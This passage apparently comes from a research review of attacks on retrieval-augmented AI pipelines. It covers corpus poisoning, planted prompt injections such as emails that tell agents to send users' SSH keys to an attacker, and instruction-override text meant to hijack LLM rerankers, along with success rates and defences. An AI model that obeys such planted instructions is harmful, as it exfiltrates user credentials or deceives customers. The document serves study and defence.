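The conclusion that single-stage attacks should often fail rests on premise 1 and on the assumption that text can do well at one stage without doing well at the next. The conclusion that joint attacks should survive rests on premises 2 and 3. Premises 4 and 5 were roughly true of the image classifiers with detectors, where both stages received the same image and neither stage's verdict depended on what else was submitted. If these two premises are false for documents, attacks could do better or worse than the earlier results suggest.

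### When one document out of many is enough

Premise 1 is hard to deny for a single document, since, as *Re:CAP* (2026) points out, reranking can't rescue a document the retriever missed.

But the seller might list the same blender twenty times, each with a different description that has a 6% chance of getting it recommended. If the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. If they all succeeded or failed together, it would still be 6%. The premise is true, because each successful description has passed every stage, but an attack that usually fails could still benefit the seller.

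A document could also help an attack without reaching the generator, because its text could change where a listwise reranker ranks another document. And because the system retrieves chunks, a false sentence can reach the generator without the rest of its page. Given these exceptions, all of which help the attacker, Premise 1 is safer if it requires only that some injected text reach the generator.

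### Stages that select for relevance

Spam filters are meant to recognise unwanted mail, whereas retrievers and most rerankers are meant to find text that is useful for answering a question. *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (2025) reproduces a reranking prompt whose only criterion is relevance, with no mention of truth or the author's intentions.

Developers don't usually test for these either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) notes that standard retrieval benchmarks label only whether a document is on topic. *Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs!* (2025) gives the example of someone asking whether lemon cures cancer. An ordinary retriever may return passages that mention both lemon and cancer, including misinformation, and miss the clinical evidence.

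This makes premise 2 quite plausible for knowledge poisoning. Suppose the seller copies the description that ranks first for "quiet blender" and changes only the product's name. The copy is about as relevant as the original, so the retriever and the reranker should score it about as highly, even if everything it says about noise is false of the seller's blender. An attacker who faces a detector has no comparably simple method, because the detector is designed to reject what the attacker needs to submit. In a retrieval pipeline, a false claim is more likely to fail at the generator, which may also receive four other documents that contradict the claim.

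A document containing only a command to recommend a certain blender would have little to do with any customer's question, so a relevance stage would probably drop it without detecting an attack. The attacker can avoid this by putting the command inside a relevant document. Tamber and Lin (2025) tested a similar method in *Illusions of Relevance*, using random sentences to represent any message an attacker might want to spread. They took the passage a model scored highest for a query, inserted an unrelated sentence at the beginning, and added the result to the collection as a new passage.

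Four rerankers that score each passage separately placed the altered passage first at most 7.2% of the time, but in the top five 42% to 74% of the time. GPT-4o, which Tamber and Lin asked to grade relevance from 0 to 3, gave 53% of the altered passages a 3 and 98% at least a 2. When the researchers instead inserted the query once at the start of a random passage, leaving the passage as a whole irrelevant, GPT-4o never gave it a 2 or a 3, but the four rerankers put such passages in the top five 9% to 37% of the time.

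The inserted sentences were not commands, so this experiment doesn't show whether a language-model reranker would follow an inserted command and rank the document higher. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tests this, but it puts the attack into all the irrelevant candidates, whereas a seller can normally edit only their own documents.

Developers can build some attack detection into a selection stage. *ReliableRAG* (2026), for example, has a model rate each document's credibility from 0 to 10. Signs of relevance are harder to use for detection, because useful documents show them too. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that rejects documents containing too many of the question's words, with rare words counting for more. At a strict setting, injected documents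 built around four of those words reached the top ten for only 5.3% of the questions in one scientific collection. But when there was no attack, the same setting reduced the quality of the results from 0.465 to 0.082, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

### Writing without an original

In most of the image experiments, the attacker started from a given picture and could change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that few real attackers work under this rule. They distinguish five degrees of freedom. The attacker may have to

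- make a change that nobody can detect
- preserve the content of a given input
- submit something that looks genuine to a person
- include certain content, in whatever form
- meet no condition at all.

They couldn't find a convincing real case of the first. Their main example of the fourth is email spam, which has to contain the advertisement but needn't resemble any earlier message.

Someone who adds a new document to a collection is in much the same position as the spammer. The document must contain the false claim or the instruction, but the attacker can choose everything else. The seller has less freedom because the text must still describe a blender and, in the tests by Yin and colleagues, the attacker only adds to an existing description. The seller can still add whole sentences that any reader would notice, and the customer may never see them because the assistant shows its own reply.

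In the notation used for detectors, a successful attack lies in C ∩ D ∩ B, where B is the set of inputs the attacker is able or willing to use. Making B larger can't remove a solution and may add some, so letting the attacker write freely makes premise 2 more likely to be true. The attacker also has far more texts to search through, but can narrow the search because it is easy to guess what a relevant product description looks like, unlike which pixel changes a detector will accept.

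An attacker who can write freely can also more easily avoid filters that look for odd text. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The filter worked against strings produced by gradient-based attacks, but it couldn't separate ordinary documents from those in which the attacker had inserted the query or paraphrased the text fluently.

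The document must include certain content, though, which helps the defender. A false claim written for the generator to repeat has to be in words the generator can process, so another model or a person checking the catalogue can read it too. Small changes to pixels, by contrast, contain no message that a person could read.

### An attack on an unknown question

Premise 3 is about what the attacker can find out. In the face and voice experiments, the attacker supplied the whole altered input and could test it on a surrogate first. In a retrieval pipeline, each stage evaluates the document together with a question that someone else writes. Even a seller with perfect copies of all three models wouldn't know what the next customer will type. A description optimised for "quiet blender" might do badly when a customer asks for "a blender that won't wake the baby".

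This helps the defender, but less when the questions are predictable. The attacker can write for several wordings at once, as Nie and colleagues do. Sung and colleagues found that injected documents sometimes reached the top ten with only two words of a long question.

Access to the models also matters. The attackers in the study by Nie and colleagues have either surrogates of the same type as the target's models or the reranker's scores. An ordinary seller has neither and can only ask the assistant to recommend a blender and see what it picks. But the seller knows without any access that the first two stages reward relevance, which is a more useful starting point than an attacker has against an unknown detector.

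### Competing for five places

Premise 4 is false for most retrieval pipelines. A typical detector compares an input's score with a fixed threshold t, so it accepts a document d for a query q if

s(q, d) ≥ t.

A system that keeps the top k documents accepts d, ignoring ties, if

s(q, d) > the k-th highest score among the other documents.

This is also a threshold, but it depends on the other documents' scores and changes with every query. The table shows invented scores for an injected document that scores 0.72 on two queries.

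| Query | Five best scores among the other documents | Fixed threshold of 0.70 | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blender for a 12-volt boat socket" | 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.61, 0.58 | accepts | accepts, in third place |
| "quiet blender" | 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | accepts | rejects, in sixth place |

The same document has the same score in both rows, but it gets through only where there is little competition. Even a mediocre single-stage attack could succeed on the first query, while a joint attack might fail on the second despite scoring fairly highly at every stage. Competition still matters when a reranker scores each document separately, because the system keeps only the best few. In a listwise reranker, the other documents can also influence how the model evaluates this one.

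Keeping a fixed number of documents is common practice, according to *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems* (Xia, Yamangil and Wang, 2026). *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (Song, Fang and colleagues, 2026) criticises this practice because the distribution of scores differs so much between queries, and proposes choosing the cutoff from the shape of each query's list of scores. Whether a document is kept would still depend on the other documents' scores.

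If competition matters this much, attackers should do best on subjects that few people have written about. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, invented 56 such subjects, such as the claim that small aircraft at an air show are always red, and published one web page on each. When they asked three chatbots about these subjects, the pages appeared in 31% of 504 answers, including answers that only listed a page as a source. The 15 pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine never appeared, so a lack of competition didn't help pages that the search couldn't find. The study didn't systematically compare these subjects with well-covered ones, so it can't show how much of the success was due to the lack of competition.

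*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots, does compare different kinds of question. Its questions were about false claims from a network of Kremlin-linked websites, and 34 of 416 answers cited the network. Nearly all of the 34 were answers to questions about obscure details that reputable outlets hadn't covered. This fits the same explanation, though the audit used only 13 questions, and the obscure ones also matched the network's articles more closely.

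Some evidence points in the other direction. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that attacks did better on a collection with a larger number of relevant documents per query than on two others. The paper speculates that this made the collection easier to attack, but the three collections also differ in other ways.

Attackers also compete with each other. Suppose twenty blender sellers all use an edit that succeeded 60% of the time when one seller tested it alone. The assistant recommends three products, so at most three of the twenty sellers, or 15%, can succeed for any one customer. A success rate measured with a single attacker may therefore poorly predict the rate in a shop where many sellers use the attack. The lower rate doesn't help the customer if all three recommendations still come from sellers who cheated.

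### Cutting and reordering

Premise 5 was false for the voice attacks that altered a spectrogram, because much of the alteration was lost in conversion to sound. For documents, the closest equivalent to this conversion is chunking. If a cut separates the attacker's instruction from the paragraph that made the page relevant, the generator may receive only the harmless paragraph. Nie and colleagues found that existing attacks matched the query much less closely when the system used small chunks.

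This helps the defender against attacks that depend on the whole page, but much less against a false claim that fits into one relevant sentence. The attacker can also write every paragraph so that it works on its own.

Whether a planted passage is retrieved also depends on how the system combines the pieces of a page. Suppose the planted passage matches the query with a score of 0.9, while two other passages from the same page score 0.3 each. If the retriever scores them separately, the planted passage is ranked by its own 0.9. The RAGPart defence of Pathmanathan and colleagues instead averages the embeddings of several passages before comparing them with the query. If the score is a dot product, the average of the three scores (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5, which may be too low for the page to be retrieved. An attacker who can write the whole page could respond by making all three passages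 match the query.

Reranking changes a document's position but not its words. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models often give more weight to text at the beginning and end of their input than to text in the middle. A description that succeeded against the generator from first place in a frozen-context evaluation might therefore fail from third place out of five. A description that failed from third place could also succeed if the reranker moves it to first, so reranking can help either the attacker or the defender.

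## Reaching the reranker: attacks on retrieval

Most studies of attacks on retrieval pass the retriever's first five results straight to the generator. A retriever that feeds a reranker would normally return a longer list, which would still include any document in the first five. The retrieval rates in these studies therefore, if anything, underestimate how often an attacker's document would reach a reranker, but they don't measure whether it would survive reranking.

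### One document with two jobs

Zou and colleagues built PoisonedRAG around a division of labour. One part of the injected document gets it retrieved, and the other part makes the generator give the attacker's answer. Let Q be the question, R the answer the attacker wants, D the collection and Γ the set of injected documents. TopK(Q, D ∪ Γ) is the set of k documents that the retriever returns, and G(Q, X) is the generator's answer after it reads the documents X. Each injected document P should meet two conditions:

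- Retrieval condition: P ∈ TopK(Q, D ∪ Γ)
- Generation condition: G(Q, {P}) = R.

The attack succeeds if G(Q, TopK(Q, D ∪ Γ)) = R. Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary, but the second is a substitute for this goal. It assumes the generator receives only P, while the real generator also receives everything else the retriever returned. The substitute is convenient because the attacker can check it on their own language model, without access to the target.

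When attackers can't inspect or query the retriever, they use the question itself as the retrieval part, since no text resembles the question more closely.

The main experiment used three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, with 100 questions for each. The researchers injected five documents per question, and the retriever sent its five best matches straight to the generator, with no reranker. When the attackers had no access to the retriever, the attack succeeded for 88% to 99% of questions across eight language models. With Google's PaLM 2, the rates were 97% on Natural Questions (real Google searches), 99% on HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and 91% on MS MARCO (Bing searches).

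These rates are so high partly because the attacker injected five documents and only five places were available. On Natural Questions, 96% of the texts that reached the generator came from the attacker, so the generator had almost no other text to check the false claim against.

Zou and colleagues also tested documents that served only one of the two purposes. In the table, "retrieved" is the share of injected documents that the retriever returned, and "success" is the share of questions on which the attack worked. Success can be higher because one retrieved document may be enough for the attack to work on a question.

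| Injected text | Natural Questions: retrieved | Success | HotpotQA: retrieved | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| String optimised against a generator | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

The first two rows fit the pattern from voice and face recognition, where an attack built for one stage usually failed at another. The third row doesn't fit, because on HotpotQA the retriever returned the false passage almost every time, even though nobody had optimised the passage for it. The retriever did so because a false answer to a question is on the same subject as the question. So the pattern applies well to optimised strings but only partly to false claims.

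The system closest to a reranker in these experiments was CRAG, in which a small model judges how relevant the retrieved texts are. PoisonedRAG still succeeded 74% to 78% of the time. Reranking reduced its success much more in a pipeline described in a later section.

### Getting an instruction retrieved

Chang, Bao and colleagues point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026) that most earlier tests of indirect prompt injection assumed the model would receive the planted instruction. Some, for example, had the user ask about the "latest email" and made that email the malicious one. When Chang and colleagues added an unoptimised instruction to 11 standard search collections, the retriever never returned it in the top five results.

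They then added a short retrieval fragment, which only serves to bring the whole document's embedding closer to the question's. An automated search finds the fragment by requesting up to 150,000 embeddings per question, which cost $0.21 with two of the commercial models tested and $0.76 with the most expensive one. The attacker has to know the question and be able to get embeddings from the target's embedding model, but doesn't need the model's parameters or the contents of the collection.

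With one injected document per question, a fragment of five to ten tokens was enough for near-perfect retrieval on seven of the collections. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments, about 15 tokens typically achieved a rate above 80%. The abstract reports near-100% retrieval "across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models", but the researchers tested only 18 of the 88 possible combinations. They tested one embedding model on all 11 collections and all eight models on one collection of financial questions. On that collection, OpenAI's model returned the injected document 90% of the time, and the other seven models returned it every time.

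Chang and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that almost any language model can be reliably hijacked once the document is retrieved. The instruction told the generator to answer "Yes" to everything, and it worked at least 90% of the time in only 25 of 132 combinations of language model and collection. On HotpotQA, where retrieval was nearly perfect, success ranged from 10% to 80% depending on the language model.

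### The email experiment

Chang and colleagues also attacked assistants that can search a user's email and run programs. They used a real mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the energy company's emails, and had a language model write ten questions that the mailbox's owner might often ask. For each question, they planted one email telling the assistant to run a program that sends the user's SSH keys (login credentials for other computers) to the attacker. The user asked only the ordinary question, which didn't mention the planted email.

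The table gives the share of runs in which the keys were sent. In the last three rows, the retriever returned the planted email every time.

| Planted text | GPT-4o, one agent | GPT-4o, several agents | GPT-4o mini, one agent | GPT-4o mini, several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction placed directly in the context | 2% | 58% | 4% | 54% |
| Question + instruction | 2% | 56% | 18% | 56% |
| Fragment + instruction | 4% | 72% | 26% | 42% |
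| Fragment + question + instruction | 2% | 80% | 22% | 36% |

The paper's headline figure of 80% is for a team of agents running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A single GPT-4o agent sent the keys in only 2% to 4% of runs, although it received the planted email just as reliably. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that runs programs for the team sees only a request from another agent, so it has less reason to be suspicious.

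The first row is a frozen-context evaluation, which underestimated the best attack on the GPT-4o team (58% against 80%) and overestimated the same attack on the GPT-4o mini team (54% against 36%). A likely reason is that the generator also reads the text added for the retriever, which may make the instruction seem more relevant to the user's question or may distract from the instruction. But each figure comes from five repetitions of ten questions, and some rates varied by around 20 percentage points between repetitions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

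In another task, the planted email told the assistant to spread a phishing link. Assistants often reworded the user's question before searching. With GPT-4o, an email that copied the original question reached the first five results only 56% of the time, while emails with the optimised fragment always reached them.

### One document and no access to the retriever

The attacker in those experiments could query the embedding model. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can query neither the retriever nor the generator and can add only one document per question. In its attack, CorruptRAG, the document includes a copy of the question so that it will be retrieved, as in PoisonedRAG. Unlike in PoisonedRAG, the attacker also writes in the document that the correct answer is out of date, because the generator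 will probably also read texts that give that answer. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer.

The table shows results for Natural Questions with one injected document per question. The ranges cover four GPT models, and the CorruptRAG row is for the version in which a language model rewrites the document.

| Attack | Retrieved | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text optimised only for the retriever | 100% | 2–6% |
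| PoisonedRAG | 99% | 52–69% |
| Prompt injection | 90% | 67–85% |
| CorruptRAG | 98% | 85–95% |

CorruptRAG did about as well on the other two collections, with 99% to 100% retrieval and 86% to 97% success. All four attacks usually got past the retriever, so the large differences in success arose at the generator. With GPT-3.5, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 92% of questions in the original experiment, where its five documents helped it, but for only 54% here. It still usually met both of its conditions, but the generator was now also reading genuine documents.

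Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, also allow the attacker one document per question and no access to the target. The document presents the false answer as a recent development, with invented events and endorsements. Against four small open models, the attack succeeded on 86–91% of questions in Natural Questions, 74–80% in HotpotQA and 61–63% in MS MARCO.

The paper's retrieval rates are much less informative. They count a question as a hit if the retriever returns any of the 100 injected documents, even one written for another question. For Natural Questions, the researchers searched only 115 to 127 genuine passages instead of the full 2.7 million, so nearly half the collection was injected. Five texts drawn at random would include an injected one about 95% of the time, so the reported 100% is almost meaningless. The success rates are better evidence of retrieval, since a model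 would rarely give the attacker's answer without reading the document that contains it.

The MS MARCO test had 9,139 genuine passages, so an injected document was much less likely to be retrieved by chance. The retriever returned a ToxicRAG document for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded for 61–63%, so most of its failures probably occurred at retrieval. PoisonedRAG's documents were retrieved more often, for 88% of questions, but its attack succeeded for only 34–43%, so most of its failures came after retrieval.

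These numbers are rough. Each comes from a single run, and ToxicRAG scored 88% in one experiment and 71% in another with the same stated settings. Its lead of 0 to 11 percentage points over the best competing attack is too small to show that it is better.

Copying the question also makes a document easy to recognise. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removes retrieved texts containing a close match to the question. The filter reduced the success rates of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and prompt injection to below 12%. A cross-encoder reranker worked less well against these attacks, because copying the question also raises a document's relevance score. The paper's own attack avoids copying the question. On HotpotQA, with ten injected documents per question, its success rate averaged 62% against GPT-5.4 mini and 55% against Claude Haiku 4.5 across the defences tested.

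### Adding keyword search

The attacks that copy the question score well on both keywords and meaning. An attack built only for an embedding model may share few words with the question, which should lower its keyword score. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested this on 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security.

Thornton's attack uses two documents, one that looks harmless and one with harmful instructions. A gradient-based search optimised them for embedding similarity. With dense retrieval alone, both documents appeared among the first five results (co-retrieval) in 38% of 50 attempts. When Thornton added BM25, co-retrieval fell to 0%.

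The hybrid retriever scores each document as

α × v + (1 − α) × b,

where v is the embedding score and b the BM25 score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each query. To take invented numbers, let α be 0.7. An injected document with a perfect embedding score of 1 but a keyword score of 0.1 gets 0.73, while a genuine one with 0.8 and 0.7 gets 0.77 and beats it. Co-retrieval was 0% for all three values of α that Thornton tried (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). Simply adding keywords to the documents didn't help the attacker in any of 25 configurations.

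The retriever adds the two scores, so a document needs only a high enough total and doesn't have to pass separate keyword and embedding tests, as it would in a serial filter. Thornton also tested an attack optimised for both scores at once, and the hybrid retriever returned both documents in all 25 attempts at every value of α.

However, the 0% and the 100% aren't directly comparable, because Thornton ran the joint attack on a sample of only 2,000 documents and gives no result for the embedding-only attack on that sample. In a separate test on 2,000 Wikipedia articles, embedding-only attacks had 100% co-retrieval even with the hybrid retriever. Some of the joint attack's success may be due to weaker competition.

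The abstract gives the joint attack's success rate as 20–44%, compared with 38% for the original attack on dense retrieval. But the joint attack's figures also require that the documents rarely appear for harmless questions. By that standard, the original attack succeeded only 6% of the time. The paper's figures therefore don't show that a joint attack on hybrid retrieval is less successful than the original attack was against dense retrieval alone.

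The attack may also succeed without co-retrieval, which would make co-retrieval too strict a test. The harmless-looking document never caused harmful output on its own, but Thornton doesn't report whether the harmful one did, or how often the hybrid retriever returned it without the other.

Sung and colleagues tested a different hybrid retriever, which merges BM25's ranking with one based on meaning. A single document containing the full question reached the top ten results for every question in SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, and for 88.9% of questions in NFCorpus, a medical collection. Hybrid retrieval therefore seems to hinder mainly attacks that ignore keywords. These may include the short fragments used by Chang and colleagues, who didn't test hybrid retrieval.

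### What moves the retrieval rate

Retrieval depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the question. Sung and colleagues separately examined SciFact questions with at least eight words, not counting very common ones. When they injected five documents built around two randomly chosen words from the question, at least one reached the hybrid retriever's top ten for 39.5% of these questions. The rate rose to 89.5% with four words and 100% with the full question. Once a document contains the full question, adding attack text has little effect on retrieval. With a modern embedding model, the retrieval rate stayed at 100% on SciFact and fell from 100% to 98.8% on NFCorpus. The two parts of a PoisonedRAG document therefore needn't interfere with each other at the retriever, at least when the attacker knows the exact question.

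Rewording the question weakens these attacks only modestly. When Zou and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the questions, PoisonedRAG's success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Chang and colleagues' attack lost less than 10% of its retrieval on most collections, and optimising for several paraphrases at once recovered all of the loss. A paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, though, so these attackers had an easier task than a seller who has to guess the question.

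The size of the collection matters surprisingly little, because pages about other subjects add little competition. PoisonedRAG succeeded for 94% to 100% of questions on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million texts. Chang and colleagues achieved near-perfect retrieval both on a collection of 5.4 million documents and on NFCorpus, which has only a few thousand.

Chang and colleagues measured this competition as the similarity between the question and the fifth-best genuine document. This similarity averaged about 0.64 on NFCorpus, where their attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 for those where it failed.

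Injecting more documents helps the attacker mostly by pushing out genuine ones. When Sung and colleagues injected five documents per question instead of one, the share of NFCorpus questions with an injected document in the first ten results rose only from 88.9% to 91.0%. On SciFact, that share was already 100% with one injected document, but the share of questions with a relevant genuine document in the first ten fell from 64.7% to 54.7%. Losing genuine documents can greatly affect the generator's output, as PoisonedRAG's results with one and five injected documents suggest.

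An attacker who optimises for embeddings also has to know, or guess, which embedding model the target uses. Chang and colleagues found that fragments built on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the eight models, including OpenAI's own. Fragments built on any of the other seven worked at most 30% of the time against OpenAI's. In a small test on a security company's documentation, Thornton found that none of three attacks built for other collections and a different embedding model got through, but all three did after he rebuilt them with the target's model. An attacker who copies the question doesn't need to know the embedding model, and Zhang and colleagues found that copying got at least 98% of CorruptRAG's documents past each of three retrievers on Natural Questions.

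## Existing attacks measured through retriever, LLM reranker and generator

Most of the retrieval attacks described so far targeted pipelines in which the retriever passes its results directly to the generator. Yin and colleagues put a language-model reranker between the two. They ran seven published attacks, each meant to get one product recommended, through the full shopping pipeline. The retriever returns ten products, the reranker orders them, and the generator recommends three of the top five.

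### How the test works

The queries and products come from Amazon's ESCI collection, in which people have labelled products as an exact match for a query, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. Yin and colleagues kept the 1,294 queries with at least 40 labelled products, then sampled 200 for a keyword retriever (BM25) and 200 for a dense retriever, with 55 queries in both samples. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was both the reranker and the generator.

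They first ran the pipeline without an attack and chose the products that the reranker placed sixth and tenth as targets. The reranker receives ten products, and only its top five reach the generator. Neither target can be recommended unless something moves it up, so the success rate without an attack is zero.

The researchers then tested each edited description in two ways. In the end-to-end test, they replaced the original description in the catalogue, rebuilt the search index and ran all three stages. In the frozen-context test, they put the edited description in the original's position in a fixed list of ten. The paper's detailed procedure and results show that the reranker still ordered this list, although the paper introduces the test as bypassing the reranker. The difference between the two tests therefore measures the retriever's effect, either from dropping the product or from changing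 its place in the reranker's input.

The attacks are of three kinds:

- The instruction override adds a fixed passage that tells the ranking model to treat this document as the most relevant one, whatever it contains.
- CORE-reason, CORE-review and TAP use persuasive text that a second language model writes and revises.
- SRP, RAF and STS are gradient-based and add about 30 optimised tokens. The attacker had full access to Qwen3-8B, which is as favourable as conditions get for these attacks.

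*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng et al., 2026) introduces the two CORE attacks. A model writes an argument for the ranking the attacker wants, and the attacker appends it to the product's description. If the target model's ranking is still too far from the desired one, the writing model revises the text. CORE-reason presents the text as an argument, while CORE-review presents it as a customer's account of buying and comparing products. TAP instead develops several drafts in parallel and continues with the ones that work best.

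### Results for products in tenth place

The table values are percentages of the 200 queries, with BM25 before the slash and the dense retriever after it. "Fixed" is the frozen-context test, in which retrieval survival is 100% by design, and "full" is the end-to-end test.

| Attack | Retrieval survival, full | Reranker's top five, fixed | Reranker's top five, full | Recommended, fixed | Recommended, full |
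|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 50.5 / 68.0 | 65.0 / 73.5 | 15.5 / 25.5 | 41.0 / 46.0 | 12.0 / 17.5 |
| CORE-review | 89.5 / 95.0 | 63.0 / 68.0 | 61.0 / 61.5 | 51.5 / 58.5 | 46.5 / 47.0 |
| CORE-reason | 91.0 / 98.5 | 60.0 / 65.0 | 62.5 / 72.5 | 44.5 / 54.5 | 48.0 / 59.0 |
| TAP | 89.5 / 87.0 | 59.5 / 60.5 | 40.5 / 45.5 | 57.0 / 56.5 | 39.5 / 41.0 |
| SRP | 74.0 / 79.5 | 4.0 / 8.0 | 3.0 / 6.5 | 2.0 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
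| RAF | 78.0 / 75.5 | 3.5 / 6.5 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 1.5 / 2.0 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
| STS | 66.5 / 76.0 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 3.5 | 2.0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 |

The average success rate across all attacks and both retrievers fell from 30.0% in the fixed test to 22.7% in the full pipeline, but the change varied widely by attack. The instruction override lost two thirds of its successes, TAP lost more than a quarter, and CORE-reason gained slightly.

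The attacks also failed at different stages. Of 400 attempts with the instruction override, 237 got past the retriever, 82 reached the generator and 59 ended in a recommendation. For TAP, the counts were 353, 172 and 161. Nearly all of TAP's failures happened before the generator, mostly at the reranker. The generator recommended 94% of the TAP products it received and 79% of the CORE-reason products, compared with the 60% expected if it picked three of five products at random. CORE-reason did better than TAP overall because more of its products got past the retriever and reranker.

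### Why the instruction override loses at retrieval

The override's passage is the same for every product and doesn't mention blenders. Its extra length lowers the description's BM25 score, and in a dense retriever the passage moves the description's embedding towards text about instructions and rankings. Across both retrievers, 41% of the edited products dropped out of the first ten results.

At the reranker, the same passage moved products from tenth place to an average of 3.8 in the fixed test, further than any other attack did. A listwise reranker is vulnerable to this because it reads its own instructions and the sellers' text in one prompt.

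*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced this attack in two versions. One changes the model's task from finding a relevant passage to finding a marked one. The other, which Yin and colleagues used, keeps the task but redefines relevance to favour the marked passage. Qian and colleagues gave ranking models small sets of passages and inserted the attack text into one that the model hadn't ranked first. When the models ranked four passages at once, redefining relevance put the marked passage first 28.6% of the time with Qwen3-8B, 97.6% with the larger Qwen3-32B and 99.9% with GPT-4.1 mini.

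Qian and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable, presumably because they are better at following instructions, including planted ones. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, an earlier paper by the team that built the shop pipeline, repeated the experiments and mostly got similar rates. Vulnerability rose fairly steadily with size among Google's Gemma 3 models but varied irregularly with size in the Qwen3 family. When the models compared two passages at a time, the smallest Qwen3 model obeyed the task-replacing version of the attack 99.9% of the time, more often than any larger one.

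The model's design mattered more than its size. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, which reads the whole input in both directions before generating output. When it compared passages in pairs or picked the best of a small set, the attacks succeeded only about 3% of the time. But it never produced a valid listwise ranking with the prompt used, so a shop couldn't simply swap it into this pipeline.

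The same paper found that planted text usually does more damage at the end of a passage than at the beginning. Collections with short passages also tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because the planted text makes up more of what the model reads. Product listings are often short, and Yin and colleagues put the override at the end.

Qwen3-8B was one of the models that followed this version of the attack least often in listwise tests, so the override might do much better in the shop with a reranker that follows it more often. Even then, at most 50.5% of its products could reach the generator with BM25, or 68.0% with the dense retriever, because the rest never reach the reranker.

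### Gradient attacks were weak from the start

Among the gradient-based attacks, SRP and STS end below 2%. Yin and colleagues say the same of RAF, but it reached 2.5% with BM25 (five of 200 queries) and averaged 2.0% over both retrievers. They attribute the collapse to the earlier stages, where the retriever drops about a quarter of these products and the reranker places the rest low because the attacker optimised the strings for the generator.

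In the fixed test, by contrast, these attacks succeeded no more than 2.5% of the time even though none were lost at retrieval. The researchers also gave the fixed list of ten directly to the generator, without a reranker, and it recommended the attacked product, which was listed tenth, only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time. So the strings hardly worked even on the model the attacker had optimised them for.

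The paper doesn't examine why. The generator's prompt differs from the one used in earlier evaluations, which may be one reason, since a string tuned to one list and one wording may have little effect with another. The researchers also halved the number of optimisation steps for STS to save computing time, although they report that more steps mostly brought no improvement in a sample of 50 queries. We can therefore infer little from these results about how a gradient attack that does work on its generator would perform. They do show that retrieval would remove about a quarter of such products, because adding 30 tokens of unrelated text is enough to push them out of the first ten.

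### Why query-aligned text moves up

CORE-reason did better in the full pipeline than in the fixed test because its text helps at retrieval. The examples given to the writing model lead it to mention the customer's query several times, which raises the text's score with both retrievers. Only 5% of the products dropped out of the first ten. With the dense retriever, 171 of the 200 products ranked higher than tenth after reranking.

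CORE-reason gets past the retriever because its text is about the query, even though nobody optimised it for retrieval. For example, an argument for buying a quiet blender mentions quiet blenders. The retriever returned the false passages in PoisonedRAG for much the same reason. However, the attacker wrote each CORE-reason text for the query used in the test, and a real seller would have to guess that query.

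CORE-reason seemed to work better with the dense retriever than with BM25. On the 55 queries common to both samples, the product ranked about 2.2 places higher with the dense retriever and reached the generator about 20 percentage points more often. Yin and colleagues call this the only consistent difference between the retrievers. But they ran 14 such comparisons, and none of the differences remains significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

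### Frozen-context tests can also underestimate

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated these attacks, but their own results for products in sixth place don't fit that conclusion well. The next table averages the results for the two retrievers and adds the test in which the generator received the ten products directly, which is the closest to how earlier studies worked. The averages aren't in the paper but were calculated from its figures.

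| Attack | Tenth place: generator only | Fixed list with reranker | Full pipeline | Sixth place: generator only | Fixed list with reranker | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 11.0% | 43.5% | 14.8% | 27.2% | 45.3% | 29.0% |
| CORE-review | 30.2% | 55.0% | 46.8% | 64.8% | 58.0% | 66.3% |
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% | 62.0% | 56.0% | 69.5% |
| TAP | 77.5% | 56.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% | 56.0% | 56.3% |
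| SRP | 1.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 11.5% | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| RAF | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 12.8% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
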